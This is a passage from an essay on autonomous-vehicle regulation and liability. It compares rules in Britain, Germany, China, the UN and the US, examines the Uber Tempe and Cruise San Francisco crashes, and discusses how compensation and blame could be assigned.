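Any comparison with human drivers should use people who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, so that self-driving cars can't pass by beating an average that includes drunk drivers. The department rejected a numerical target, partly because small early fleets won't produce enough data to check whether they meet it. That is reasonable for deaths, but less so for minor crashes, which are more common.

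The department also assumes that if a car behaves like a careful driver, a fleet of such cars will be as safe as careful drivers. San Francisco's power cut is a counterexample, because hundreds of cars can each stop cautiously and together block an ambulance. The annual review that the Act requires may catch such problems, but only after they happen.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026 (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026), and the government expects the full system to be in place by late 2027 (Beyond the Vote, 2026). Until then, companies can seek permits for passenger services. In London, ministers issue the permit but need the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. The city has no say over tests. The London Assembly committee wants ministers to hand the licensing power to the city, which already licenses taxis. A city that can consent only once, before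 the service starts, has little control if traffic gets worse later.

### Germany, China and the United Nations

Germany's 2021 law allows Level 4 cars on public roads within operating areas that local authorities approve. It also adopts the ethics commission's rules that a car must put human life first and must not choose victims by personal characteristics. A human "technical supervisor" must be able to switch the system off and approve manoeuvres remotely.

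In China, much of the detailed law is local. Shenzhen's rules, in force since August 2022, make the owner or manager of a driverless car pay when the car is at fault, and let them recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. National guidance from 2023 lets robotaxi operators replace the person aboard with a remote safety officer if the city government agrees, with at least one officer for every three cars. Waymo has about one remote assistance worker for every 43 cars, though the two jobs aren't identical.

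In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully automated driving, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as number 185. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their tests are credible, record data in the car and keep reporting on its performance after launch. The safety standard is again a competent and careful human driver. UN News expected the regulation to take effect within about a month, but the Department for Transport expected early 2027, which fits the usual waiting period better.

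Countries that apply the regulation will be able to accept the same safety approval. The United States and China supported the work but don't belong to the agreement behind such regulations, so they would have to adopt the requirements separately. Approval applies to a type of vehicle and doesn't determine how many of them a city must accept.

### American states, cities and Congress

In the United States, the federal government regulates how vehicles are built, while states license drivers and write traffic law, a division that was not designed for a vehicle that is also the driver. Federal officials are now drafting requirements for how self-driving cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). They have also given Amazon's Zoox the first commercial exemption for a driverless car, according to Reason's *The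 Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026).

Congress has been slower. The SELF DRIVE Act would set national safety standards, allow cars without steering wheels and override state laws on self-driving cars (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads*, 2026). A House subcommittee approved it by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026 (FastDemocracy, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, 2026). Debbie Dingell, a Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her support and voted against it, though she still expected an eventual deal (Smart Cities Dive, 2026).

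Rules for self-driving commercial vehicles, such as lorries that cross state lines, have advanced more easily. In May another House committee approved them 62 to 2 as part of a $580 billion transport bill, but in June it was still unclear whether Congress would agree on rules for other self-driving vehicles (Holland & Knight, 2026). Another bill, introduced by a congressman from the San Francisco area, would set national standards to keep self-driving cars from obstructing emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

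Cities have the least power to set rules. In California, state agencies issue the permits, and San Francisco can object but not refuse. Texas has barred its cities from regulating self-driving cars since 2017. Statewide rules on braking or crash reports make sense because they spare companies from changing their software at every city boundary, but that benefit hardly justifies stopping a city from closing a street outside a school to empty self-driving cars.

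California has closed a gap in how police handle traffic violations by driverless cars. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver. Since July 2026, officers have been able to issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the company, which must pass it on to the DMV. The notice carries no automatic fine, but it puts the violation on record with the DMV, which can restrict the company's permit, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving.

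### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crossing. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, at the wheel.

The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't calculate that she was crossing the car's path. Engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to avoid braking for false alarms. The car hit her at about 39 mph.

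Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the crash in 17 of 20 versions and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the rest. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew in each car from two people to one.

Investigators concluded that the crash was probably caused by Vasquez not watching the road, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. They also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers too little and failing to guard against the complacency that sets in when a machine usually works. They attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. Other factors they cited were Arizona's weak oversight, where Herzberg crossed the road and her impairment by drugs.

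A county prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of outcome a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human takes the blame, protecting the company and its technology, despite having had little control over the system. Vasquez had a duty to watch the road and failed to do so. But Uber had given one person the job of watching the road for hours in case the system made a rare mistake, and only she faced criminal charges.

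Even without a safety driver, a person with limited control over a self-driving car can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame when the system fails. This could happen to Germany's technical supervisors, or to the remote worker who told a Waymo in Austin that a school bus wasn't loading. A fair investigation would examine how many cars that worker was helping, how clear the image was and why one wrong answer was enough to send the car past the bus.

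### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, knocking her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, and fled. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

When Cruise's staff met regulators the next day, more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. The company played a video of the crash at the meetings, but the connection was poor, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left it out of its first written report to NHTSA and its press statements, which described the car as braking hard to limit the impact.

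California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, calling the cars unsafe and accusing the company of misrepresenting its safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide, recalled 950 cars and lost its chief executive. A law firm that Cruise hired blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but didn't find that staff had meant to deceive them. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence the investigation.

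The penalties came to about 2.1 million dollars: 112,500 to the state commission, 1.5 million to NHTSA and 500,000 under the agreement with prosecutors. That was small for a business on which General Motors had spent billions. Losing the permit hurt far more, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. The threat of suspension therefore gives companies a much stronger reason to be honest than a fine of this size, provided that the regulator finds out when they are not. Requiring companies to hand over the complete sensor recording within a day would make the regulator more likely to find out.

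### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We usually hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control. If a machine learns its behaviour from experience, its makers may be unable to predict what it will do, and the machine can't be blamed either. There might then be nobody who deserves blame for the harm it causes.

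Neither Tempe nor San Francisco fits this description, because identifiable people made the decisions. People at Uber programmed the delay, disabled the brakes and removed the second crew member. People at Cruise decided what to tell regulators. Responsibility was difficult to assign because many people had each contributed, and it was legally easier to prosecute one driver than to trace decisions through a company.

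A large end-to-end network comes closer to creating a real gap in responsibility, because the behaviour that injures someone may be one that no engineer chose. But engineers can foresee that such a system will sometimes fail in ways they can't predict. They can be blamed for releasing it with too little testing, or for failing to restrict it after early warnings. If they did everything a careful developer could have done, there may be nobody to blame, as with some medical accidents. The victim still needs compensation, and a company can owe it even if it did nothing wrong.

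### Paying victims without settling blame

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. The defect may be a mistake in making an individual car, an unsafe design or a missing warning. In many American states, someone who claims a design defect has to show that a safer design was feasible. That would have been fairly easy in Tempe, where the car's built-in emergency braking was the safer design. If the claim concerns a neural network, the victim may need experts to show that different training would have prevented the crash.

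A new European Union directive treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

Operator liability concerns how a company runs its cars. An operator might be negligent if it had too few remote staff, ignored a known fault or sent a car outside its operating limits. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove negligence or a defect. Germany already holds a vehicle's keeper strictly liable. If the car was driving itself, the keeper's liability for deaths and injuries in one crash is capped at a total of 10 million euros.

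Suppose a pedestrian loses $60,000 in pay and medical bills, and proving a software defect would cost $150,000. If she has to pay for that proof herself, suing makes no sense. Under strict liability, she only has to show that the car hit her, and the operator's insurer pays. The insurer can then pursue the manufacturer at its own expense. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 created a similar arrangement, but it covers only vehicles that ministers have listed, and Allchorne and colleagues noted in June 2026 that the list was empty.

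Strict liability with compulsory insurance is a good way to compensate people, but it leaves blame unsettled. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. The NTSB took another 20 months to explain the crash, and the criminal case lasted until 2023. If the settlement had ended the matter, other companies would have learned nothing about the one-second delay. Independent investigators should examine every serious crash whether or not the victim has been paid, and companies shouldn't be able to use a settlement to keep the evidence secret.

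When damages depend on the victim's income, an injury in a poor district costs a company less, so the company has less financial incentive to prevent injuries there. A regulator could correct this by adding a public penalty for preventable injuries, set so that the company pays the same total for every victim.

### Harms too thinly spread for a lawsuit

In the earlier example of lane position, an update moved every car slightly closer to cyclists, and serious injuries to cyclists rose from four a year to six. Each injured cyclist could show only a one-in-three chance that the update caused the injury. Courts usually ask whether something was more likely than not the cause, so all six would lose if they had to prove that the update injured them.

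Strict liability solves that problem, because the operator pays all six. But it doesn't stop the company from shifting the risk. The update also reduced the total number of injuries, so if every injury costs the same, the company saves money even after paying every cyclist. Only a separate limit on each group's risk would prevent that shift, so Britain's draft principle about disproportionate increases is worth keeping and making more precise.

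Lawsuits are even less useful against delay. Suppose a fleet delays 100,000 people by 20 seconds each per day. If their time is worth 20 dollars an hour, the total loss is about 4 million dollars a year, but each person loses only about 40 dollars, which nobody would sue over. People suing jointly would have to separate the delay caused by the fleet from the delay caused by other traffic, and the law doesn't normally treat taking up space on a busy road as a wrong.

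A city could sometimes sue over a public nuisance, such as cars that repeatedly block a fire station. The United Nations regulation also prohibits unreasonable disruption of traffic. But regulators approving a type of car can't determine how much disruption is too much on a particular street, and a lawsuit comes after the damage.

Road charges, caps on traffic and permit conditions work better because they don't require anyone to trace the harm to a particular victim. For example, a city could charge 50 dollars each time a robotaxi blocks a lane for more than two minutes. Waymo would have owed about 80,000 dollars for the 1,593 stoppages during San Francisco's power cut. Anyone injured by the 40-minute delay to an ambulance that day would still need to bring their own claim.
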